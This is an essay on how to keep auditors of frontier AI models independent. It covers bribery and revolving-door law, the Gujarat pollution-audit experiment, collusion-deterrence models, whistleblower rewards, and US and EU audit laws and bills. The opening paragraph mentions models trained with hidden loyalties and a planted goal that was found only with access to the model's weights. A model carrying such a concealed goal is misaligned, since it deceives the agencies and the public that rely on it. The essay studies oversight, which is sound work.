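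Dillingham and colleagues worry instead that a developer might train a model to serve the interests of the officials who buy it, either under pressure or in the hope of winning contracts. Agencies have good reason to look for hidden loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but little reason to look for hidden loyalty to their own superiors. In one experiment, only auditors with access to a model's weights and training data found the goal that researchers had planted in it. Dillingham and colleagues therefore propose an evaluator that reports to Congress and has legal authority to test the models that government offices use.

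### What the law forbids and what it allows

American federal law makes it a crime to offer an official anything of value, including a job, in return for influence over an official act, or for the official to accept it. According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, other federal laws require officials to withdraw from matters involving a company they are negotiating with for a job, and prevent former officials from representing private clients in matters they handled in office. Senior officials also face a one-year restriction on contacting their former agency, with penalties of up to five years in prison.

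The EU's Staff Regulations forbid officials to accept outside payments or favours without permission, or to handle matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, former officials must notify their institution before taking a new job. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests. For the first 12 months, the institution should in principle also stop former senior officials from lobbying their old colleagues. These rules go further than the American ones, which restrict what former officials do in a new job but don't block the job itself.

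Neither system forbids an official from hoping for a job with a company they regulate. An American official can write a lenient report on a company in March, start looking for work in September and join the company in December, provided that nobody promised anything and the new job doesn't involve representing the company to the government on restricted matters. It is also lawful for companies to spend money on elections, for officials to hold investments under a waiver, and for a developer to offer an agency early access to its models. *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door* (Brezis, 2017) argues that most revolving-door activity is lawful but still distorts the economy.

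Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think their results justify a total ban on later industry jobs, though it would remove the temptation. A ban could discourage talented people from joining an agency, and the prospect of a private job may make officials work much harder.

### Whether public bodies should do the auditing

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared how nine American auditing systems divide the work between government and private auditors. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify and the possible harm to outsiders was severe or uncertain. In aviation, for instance, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it.

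Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could examine company governance and security, or test models only through their inputs and outputs, under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this. Their comparison with other industries shows what governments do there, but it doesn't measure whether audits work better as a result.

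Stein and colleagues favor public auditors mainly for their independence, because a public body faces public scrutiny and doesn't need the developer to select it again. They acknowledge that real auditors may not achieve this independence. Scrutiny is weakest for the tests they most want public bodies to run, because the information is confidential. NDTV notes that CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates language models.

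Public testing still has a strong advantage where the agency has a legal right of access, a secure budget and a director whom politicians can't easily remove. The developer then can't end the relationship or set the timetable, which are its main means of influence over private evaluators. The European Commission has a right of access, but CAISI has neither that right nor a secure director. CAISI can therefore be as dependent on developers as a private evaluator is, while also having to please its political superiors.

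Private auditors are less exposed to those superiors, which matters most when the government wants a model released or a company punished. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Such a body might resist political pressure better than CAISI, but developers would have more influence over the people who judge their models. Dividing the auditing between public and private bodies could make it harder for either the industry or the government to control the result, provided that neither body can suppress the other's findings.

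## Arrangements that work with auditors who can be bribed

A regulator that cannot tell which auditors would take a bribe can still organise audits so that bribing one auditor achieves little. Economists tested this idea in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures their emissions. The factories chose and paid their auditors, often less than proper measurements would have cost. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a different system that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested with the state's pollution board in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 factories, mostly textile plants, they randomly assigned 233 to the new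 system and left 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $960), compared with about 24,000 in the old system, and it covered the full cost of the work. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called back-checks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

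The colleges also checked a sample of factories in the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Smoke particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke particle readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

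The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories that had not hired them than at factories that had. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. It fell mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were real because the factories had records of violations. The factories had reason to fear an honest report because the board had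 cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still get business. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, auditors would have to skip some of the work.

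Paying auditors for accuracy also avoids the false reports that bounties encourage, because inventing a violation would make an auditor's report match the back-check less closely and risk lowering their pay.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), estimates that proper audits cost an extra $400 per factory each year and back-checks another $180. It values the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per factory but stresses that this figure is tentative. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to factories, so neither the auditors nor the officials make that choice.

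### What Gujarat's system would need for AI

Random assignment would remove the main cause of implicit collusion in AI auditing. If a public body assigned the next evaluator by lottery, the report would not affect the evaluator's chance of being chosen again. But the developer could still offer money or jobs, so the system would also need back-checks.

A lottery needs enough auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. For some dangerous AI abilities, perhaps only two or three organisations could do a thorough test. A developer that knew its evaluator would be one of three could do favours for all three in advance.

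Back-checks also need comparable tests. The auditors and the colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. AI evaluators often design their own tests, and an evaluator that tries harder may find an ability that another missed. A difference between two reports would then be poor evidence of dishonesty. But while a factory's pollution can change between two visits, an AI developer can preserve the exact version of a model that the auditor tested, along with the settings and logs, so that a second team can repeat the test.

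Each extra team creates a security risk, because it may see the model's weights or learn how to misuse the model. The teams could work on secure computers controlled by a public body, because a developer that ran the computers could restrict every team in the same way.

The back-checkers must also be hard to bribe. Duflo and colleagues warn against combining very rare checks with huge penalties, which is the cheapest policy in many economic models. With fewer back-checks, there are fewer people to bribe, and each bribe is worth more because more depends on each check. The back-checkers in Gujarat came from colleges that never audited these factories commercially. A back-check of an AI evaluator would be less reassuring if it were done by a rival evaluator that hoped to work for the same developer.

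### What more frequent audits achieve

In Gujarat, the researchers also tested whether more government inspections would help, raising the average from 1.4 to 3.1 per factory each year. The board cited more factories for violations, but it did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that finding more violations achieves little if punishment remains unlikely.

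*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) found a clearer effect in Indonesia, where 608 villages were about to build roads with public money. Olken told 283 of them, chosen at random, that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The others faced the usual audit chance of about 4 percent. The auditors read their findings aloud at open village meetings.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with the village's reported spending. Across the study, an average of about 24 percent of the spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, this saved more than enough money to justify the audits.

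Almost 20 percent of the spending was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Olken suggests this may be because the auditors mostly found faults in procedure rather than evidence that could prove theft. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, which suggests they replaced one form of corruption with another. Auditing every major AI release could have similar limits. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its written procedures may miss a dangerous model, and stricter controls on payments could lead developers to rely more on job offers.

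### An honest auditor who comes at random

A state with a few auditors it can trust may not need to use them for every audit. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models a company with an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who is expensive but never colludes. For AI, the evaluators that a developer hires could serve as the internal auditor, and public inspectors could serve as the external one.

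Suppose the developer, which gains $400 million from a breach and is fined $600 million if caught, hires evaluators who always hide the breach. Public inspectors examine some releases at random and always find it. If we ignore the cost of the bribes, inspecting just over two thirds of releases is enough to deter the developer. If the inspectors can also block the model before it earns anything, just over 40 percent is enough. For 20 major releases a year, that would be about 14 inspections without the power to block and 9 with it.

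Kofman and Lawarree find that auditors are useful only when they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But a heavier punishment leads the manager to offer a larger bribe. The larger bribe does not affect an external auditor who cannot be bribed, but it increases the damage if the state has mistakenly trusted one who can be.

The developer must not be able to predict which releases the inspectors will choose, because it could then behave well only for those. The inspectors also need a legal right to enter, which the European Commission has and CAISI lacks.

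### Setting two auditors against each other

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, consider what the state can do if every auditor is willing to take a bribe. It can send two auditors to examine the same company and have them report at the same time. If their reports differ, it rewards the one who told the truth and punishes the one who lied.

Let f be what the company would lose if the state learned of its violation. The company will pay at most f in total, so if it bribes both auditors equally, each gets at most f/2. An auditor who expects the other to lie will tell the truth if the reward r is more than the bribe. An auditor who expects the other to tell the truth will also tell the truth if the penalty P is at least as large as the bribe. So telling the truth is better in either case if r and P are both greater than f/2.

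If f is $10 million, the company can offer each auditor $5 million. With a reward and a penalty of $6 million each, the auditors face these payoffs in millions of dollars, with the first auditor's payoff given first:

| | Second auditor tells the truth | Second auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor tells the truth | 0, 0 | 6, −1 |
| First auditor lies | −1, 6 | 5, 5 |

The two auditors face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both lied, but each does better by telling the truth whatever the other does. With only one auditor, the state would have to match a bribe of up to $10 million every time it wanted an honest report. With two, it needs to promise a reward of only slightly more than $5 million, which it never pays if the scheme works, because neither auditor lies.

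Kofman and Lawarrée mention that the penalty could be loss of face or imprisonment instead of a fine. These alternatives would matter for AI auditors who could not pay hundreds of millions of dollars. For the $600 million fine, the state would still have to promise a reward of more than $300 million and persuade auditors that it would pay.

The second audit costs money, which Kofman and Lawarrée think may explain why such schemes are uncommon. One way to save money is to send the second auditor after only some of the favourable first reports and increase the penalty, but they find that this can fail however large the penalty is. This is because if each auditor expects the other to accept a bribe, nobody exposes anyone and nobody pays the penalty.

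In their solution, the state sometimes tells the second auditor that he is second, but the company doesn't know whether it has. An auditor who knows he is second also knows that the first one lied, so he is certain to collect the reward if he tells the truth. The company would have to offer him at least that much to keep quiet. The first auditor has to fear that an informed second auditor will follow him. In the $10 million example, suppose the state sends a second auditor after half of the favourable reports and tells half of these auditors that they are second. Their formulas show that a reward of $9 million then prevents collusion if the penalty is worth more than $21 million.

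The scheme requires proof of which auditor lied, so it works better for findings based on logs than for matters of opinion. If the state punished every auditor that reported less than its colleague, honest auditors would exaggerate to protect themselves.

The two auditors must also be unable to coordinate. Kofman and Lawarrée think a government with a very large pool of auditors could keep the two from communicating, and they note that collusion becomes more likely if the same auditors meet repeatedly. AI evaluation is a small field in which people change jobs, share research and expect to work together again.

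### How many auditors a developer has to buy

Adding auditors can also help, even without a special system of rewards. Suppose a developer can hide a breach only by bribing all k auditors, and each accepts independently with probability e. The breach then stays hidden with probability eᵏ. If e is 5 percent, the risk is 5 percent with one auditor and 0.25 percent with two.

Adding a second independent auditor to each of 20 audits reduces the chance that the developer buys at least one false result from 64 percent to about 5 percent.

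This improvement depends on the auditors being independent of each other, because otherwise a single inducement or restriction can affect both. Two auditors may rely on the same donor, which might withdraw its money from both if it fell out with them. Their staff may hope for jobs at the same developer, or their contracts may let the developer remove the same kind of evidence from both reports.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that such a shared influence makes every auditor give in. Auditors can also give in separately, and each auditor's overall chance of giving in is still 5 percent.

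| Auditors who must all give in | Risk if they are independent | Risk with a 2% shared influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

With the shared influence, adding auditors cannot reduce the risk below 2 percent. If that influence arose separately in each audit, the chance of at least one false result over 20 audits with two auditors each would be about 34 percent. A regulator may therefore gain more by choosing two auditors with different funders, employers and terms of access than by adding a third who shares these with the others.

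The auditors must also examine the same thing. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly study different subjects, so k is close to 1 for a finding on any one subject.

One honest report also has to be enough to make somebody act. If every report goes to a single agency that has a 10 percent chance of suppressing an adverse one, the total risk that a breach goes unreported or ignored stays above 10 percent however many auditors there are. But if one adverse report can stop a release, false alarms become more common. Three auditors who each wrongly report a breach 5 percent of the time would produce at least one false alarm in about 14 percent of audits.

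### Dividing powers between regulators

The same reasoning applies to public agencies. According to Kofman and Lawarrée, Laffont and Martimort found in a 1994 paper that an official's gains from secret deals rise more than proportionally with the information he or she has. Splitting the information between two regulators leaves each with less of it and less discretion to use in exchange for bribes.

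Suppose one office knows what a model can do and another knows how much a delay would cost the developer. An office that knew both could demand a bribe close to the full value of its silence to the developer. The office that knows only the model's abilities might ask for too much or too little, and the negotiations could fail.

But dividing powers can make corruption easier if the regulators need each other's consent. Suppose each of two agencies has a 5 percent chance of giving in to a bribe, independently of the other. If either can block a model alone, the developer has to bribe both, and its chance of success is 0.25 percent. If both must agree to a block, bribing either is enough, and the chance is almost 10 percent. For serious dangers, each agency should therefore be able to block a model alone, even though this lets one overcautious agency stop a safe model.

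In 2010, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet examined the separation of regulators for risky activities. One way to separate them is to have some officials inspect a company before an accident and others investigate afterwards. An agency that did both might hide evidence that its inspectors had overlooked the danger. A separate investigator doesn't have that reason to hide evidence, and the prospect of an investigation can make the inspectors more careful. With AI, this works best for smaller incidents, because an investigation after a catastrophe may come too late.

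The agencies also need separate superiors. Two American federal agencies might both give in to the same president, whereas the European Commission and California's attorney general answer to different governments. A developer could still try to influence both, but no single official could order both to drop a case.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

A developer that bribes an auditor could still be exposed by anyone else who knows of the breach. Suppose ten employees of the developer and the auditor have seen the evidence, and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is about 35 percent.

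A reward for whistleblowers can make it more expensive for a developer to buy their silence. If the state pays 20 percent of the fine to the first person who brings proof, a $600 million fine yields a $120 million reward. The developer would have to pay $1.2 billion, twice the fine, to match that reward for each of the ten employees. If the maximum fine were $1 million, the reward would be only $200,000. An employee who expected to lose a well-paid career might reasonably refuse it, so low fines weaken whistleblowing as well as deterrence.

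Whistleblower rewards, unlike schemes that pay a developer to confess its own violations, do not depend on the company's cooperation. But they can attract false accusations, as large rewards for auditors can, so the state should pay only for evidence it can check, and only after it has established the violation.

A single event, such as OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers, could discourage many employees at once, so their decisions are not independent either. A reward would work better with legal protection against dismissal and a secure way to give confidential evidence to a government body. That body should not depend on the developer or on the officials the evidence might embarrass.

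### Publishing the findings

Publishing a damning report makes it harder for an agency to ignore, because the agency then has to explain why it did nothing. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, the pollution board publishes ratings of large factories, from five stars for the least polluting to one star for the most. J-PAL says that in pilot results, public ratings made factories more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator. This suggests that publication can put pressure on officials as well as companies.

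Inviting the public to watch is less effective if people cannot judge what they see. In Indonesia, Olken tested sending hundreds of invitations per village to the meetings where project officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but the overall share of missing money did not fall measurably. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials. Anonymous comment forms helped only in villages where schools distributed them, because the village government could not then direct them to its supporters.

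Members of the public are even less able to judge most AI safety tests, so publication works only if outside experts can repeat the work or at least examine the method. It also requires a common format, since developers can otherwise choose the tests that make their models look safest. Independent researchers can often check the results for a released model, but for an unreleased one they have to rely on the people who were given access.

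Some findings should stay secret because they would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. For these findings, the auditor could give the details to at least two public bodies with different superiors, and publish its overall conclusion and a list of the tests the developer refused to allow and the documents it refused to share. A developer could still refuse access, but it could not keep the refusal secret without influencing the auditor and all of those public bodies.

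## What AI audit laws and proposals require of auditors

American lawmakers have let AI developers choose their own auditors, whereas Gujarat's reform took that choice away from factories. The American laws and bills mostly set conditions for becoming an auditor, forbid certain ties to the developer and determine who reads the report. An auditor can follow all of these rules and still be lenient in the hope of another contract.

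### California's voluntary scheme

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors.

The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), although Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, had written in late July that the bill had failed. As introduced in 2025, the bill could have protected certified developers in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Weil, a law professor, particularly objected to this protection. In January 2026 the plan was for a new state commission to set standards, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final law contains neither the protection nor the commission.

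Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome, so a lenient report is worth less to a developer than if it gave complete legal protection. Suppose a developer faces a $500 million lawsuit that it has a 40 percent chance of losing. Complete protection would be worth $200 million. If a favourable audit only reduced the chance of losing to 30 percent, it would be worth $50 million, which is still far more than any audit fee.

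The state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. It has to consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the developer it assesses. An IVO may charge that developer a reasonable market rate, but it may not agree to make its pay depend on the result. This rules out the most visible inducement, but an IVO could still be influenced by the hope that the developer will hire it again the next year.

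The agency can suspend or end an IVO's designation, for instance because of a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. Each IVO must also report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature every year. Those funding changes could show that it had come to depend on one developer. But the law doesn't require IVOs to submit their findings or the agency to repeat any of their tests. The agency might therefore learn of a lenient report only if somebody else exposed it.

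Developers can also influence the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, and rivals may stop one another from writing rules that favour a single company. But all the companies have an interest in auditors who ask for little.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO. California's legislators have tried several times to make AI audits mandatory, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists bills that lost their audit requirements, including the one that became the 2025 law on frontier developers. Business groups argued that the AI auditing profession barely existed and had no agreed procedures or consequences for misconduct. California is now trying to create the profession before requiring anyone to use it. According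 to Jefferson Public Radio, a group of experts appointed by Governor Newsom was due to report in November 2026 on whether the most powerful developers should have to accept evaluators inside their companies.

### What California's register forbids

From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law must first join the register. Under CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, although a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the developer in the matter under audit.

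The rule on future jobs is much weaker. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit, but they can apply the day after they finish. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in 2025, would have made them wait 12 months. A year's wait would not remove the hope of a job, but it would make any unspoken reward from the developer slower and less certain. The case of the patent examiners who favoured their future employers suggests that this hope can matter more than a past job.

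Accounting firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, which are much older than any written for AI auditors but were designed for a different kind of work. If the agency finds that an accounting firm has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy.

An auditor's report has to list any matters the auditor did not assess and any serious gaps in the auditor's access. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give this report only to the developer. If a developer refused to hand over important records, the auditor would have to describe the refusal in writing, but only to that developer.

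Two other provisions make it more likely that someone will expose a lenient auditor. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, so an investigator can later compare it with the report. They must not punish employees who report violations to the authorities. The agency can remove an auditor from the register, but only after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

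### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has the only American AI law that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law, SB 315, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, including whether it follows the framework it has published.

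The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in its client, but not from earning most of its income from that client, because the law requires the developer to hire and pay the auditor.

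The audit report must name the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe any material failure to comply. The developer keeps the full version. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. This is much better than California's rule, because outsiders can see and challenge the main conclusions. But if officials see only the redacted copy, they may not be able to tell any better than the public whether the evidence supports those conclusions.

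A developer writes its own framework, so if it finds the audit too demanding, weakening its promises is simpler than influencing the auditor. The law requires the developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which makes the change visible but doesn't prevent it.

AI companies had some influence on the law's audit rules. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, late amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of audits responded to concerns from Anthropic, among others. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Secure AI, a safety group, had also asked for changes, so the companies' support doesn't show that the rules are weak.

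Illinois also protects some whistleblowers. Developers' safety staff can use a state hotline, and large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to any employee who makes a report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An employee who knows that an auditor overlooked a breach therefore has a way to report it. The Illinois law protects developers' employees and AB 1405 protects auditors' employees, so a state that copied both would protect witnesses to a corrupt bargain whether they worked for the developer or the auditor.

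### Connecticut and the federal bill

Connecticut's law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a multi-year pilot. According to Weil, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely. Weil includes Connecticut among the schemes in which developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. The cap makes IVOs easier to supervise but leaves the department with few replacements if it has to remove one.

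Other states are considering similar steps. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organizations. A bill published by the New York State Senate would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. Its definition of a verifier excludes only the developer's affiliates.

Six members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In early September it was still before House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). The bill would require large developers to have annual audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours the bill, states that each of these developers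 would retain an IVO "of its choice".

The Commerce Department would set the standards for independence, and a new Under Secretary would license and oversee IVOs. An IVO would see unredacted material (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) and judge whether the developer's precautions reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This is more useful than checking whether the developer followed its own framework, because the framework may be bad. But it also gives the IVO more discretion, and a dishonest opinion about acceptable risk is harder to prove than a decision to ignore a missing document.

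The Under Secretary would belong to the same department as CAISI, the testing agency that lost two directors in 2026. A government that wanted a model released could pressure the Under Secretary, who licenses the IVOs, without contacting an IVO. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general, who don't answer to the president, opt in to receiving incident and risk reports and enforcing some of the rules.

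However, according to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas such as auditing. That could end the audits in Illinois. The overall effect on independence would depend on how many states opted in and whether they saw enough of the evidence to act on it.

### The European Union's two kinds of evaluator

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or to appoint experts who are independent of AI providers. The Commission can do so when it lacks the information to judge whether a provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The provider doesn't choose or reappoint these experts, though they may still hope to work for it later.

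Developers that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. The code makes exceptions for models that resemble one already shown to be safe, and for developers that search for an evaluator and can't find one. Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluators, but it has to give the AI Office any available reports from them, and the Commission can order its own evaluation if a report looks too favourable. The Commission could therefore recheck evaluators' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, if it has enough skilled staff and checks some favourable reports even when nothing looks wrong.

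| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Forbidden ties | Who sees the report | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Result-based pay, control by the developer | No rule | State agency |
| California AB 1405 | Developer | Usually the developer | Ties that impair judgement, job talks during the audit, some recent employees | Developer | State agency |
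| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Financial interests, result-based pay | Developer in full, officials and public with redactions | Developer, by hiring another |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Commerce Department to decide | Federal overseers | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Commission | Ties to AI providers | Commission | Commission |

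### Regulatory markets

Supporters of IVOs see no flaw in letting developers choose their auditors. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. In their scheme, the government sets a level of safety and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI developers have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. A regulator can lose its licence if its clients miss the government's targets.

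Legislators understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and a technical rule may be out of date before it takes effect. A private regulator can change its methods much faster. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the model legislation on IVOs, supports the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also argues that verifiers could keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Scholl considers this fanciful and points out that strong evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

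Scholl's main objection is that competition will favour lenient verifiers, as it did with credit ratings before 2008. The market's defence is the threat of losing the licence. How strong this threat is depends on the number of clients a verifier has. Suppose all of its n clients are equally valuable. An honest report loses one client with probability d, while a lenient report has a chance x of costing the verifier its licence and therefore all its clients. A self-interested verifier is honest only if

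nx ≥ d

If an honest report is certain to lose the client, and a lenient one loses the verifier its licence when caught, a verifier with five clients will be honest when the government catches at least 20 percent of lenient reports. A verifier with only one client would gain nothing by honesty even if it were certain to be caught. This is a problem for frontier AI, because five developers divided among five verifiers would leave each verifier with one client. More competition would then make the threat of losing the licence weaker, unless the verifiers also had valuable customers elsewhere. With fewer verifiers, each would have more to lose, but the government would find it harder to do without one. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office monitor the market's capacity, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

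The government also has to recognise a lenient report, and Weil objects that an agency that can do this has less need for private verifiers. The objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, because the government can't judge a verifier by its clients' record of catastrophes until one has happened. The objection is weaker if the agency only needs to repeat a sample of tests, since that takes far fewer experts than testing every model.

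According to Scholl, Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on a developer without cutting off their own income, whereas Fathom's verifiers could only refuse certification and perhaps lose the client. Penalties short of refusing certification let a regulator be strict about a moderate fault with less risk to its income, but the developer could still switch to another regulator afterwards.

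Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers, but Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. Gujarat's system suggests that a government could keep that competition by assigning verifiers by lottery and giving more assignments, or higher fees, to those whose results best match the repeated tests. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate instead of to please developers. This would work only for results that another team can reproduce, so it would do little to improve judgements about a company's culture or management.

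### Insurers as verifiers

Weil wants to replace the IVO with a liability insurer. The law would require AI developers to carry insurance against the harm they cause to others. The insurer would assess the risk, set the premium and write safety conditions into the policy. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the resulting accidents.

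This changes the motive for leniency more than a licence does. An IVO that approves a dangerous developer keeps the fee while the public bears the risk, but an insurer that does so bears the risk itself. If the insurer's strictness drives such a developer away, the insurer loses the premium but also avoids a bad risk. An individual inspector might still take a bribe, but the insurer would then lose money and would have a strong reason to find out.

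Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was dangerous. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy the products are usually the ones a fault would hurt, so they want strict testing. Many victims of an AI accident, however, would be neither the developer nor its customers.

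He also argues that the government would need to know little about AI, because it would only have to set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay. But choosing the minimum requires some idea of how much damage a developer could do. If legislators set the minimum too low, the insurer would have no reason to worry about damage above that amount.

Weil argues, against sceptics, that insurers can price such unfamiliar risks. They covered satellites before they had any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge more when they are uncertain, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to assess. Courts would still have to establish who caused an accident, and an insurer would have an interest in disputing the cause.

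Weil accepts that his scheme fails for the largest catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and a developer's model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves that chance would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would not insist on it. If the model instead had a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, the same safeguard would save the insurer $100 million a year, and the insurer would have good reason to demand it.

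In a disaster as large as the Covid-19 pandemic, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Weil. American law caps payments under its public–private terrorism insurance scheme at $100 billion a year, less than 1 percent of that sum.

Weil suggests several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and public oversight would continue for the risks that premiums don't reflect. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses. Every frontier developer could also owe a share of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, as nuclear operators do in the United States. Each developer would then have a reason to want its rivals' auditors to be strict, an unusual incentive among these proposals.

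He also expects the precautions that prevent ordinary losses to reduce catastrophic risk, because better containment guards against both. That is plausible for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but less so for safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon, which would prevent few ordinary insurance claims. Insurers could therefore take over much of the checking for common harms, but checking for the dangers that motivate most frontier AI laws would still require a public inspector or an auditor with other reasons to be honest.

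### Pooled funding

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, also calls for public or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

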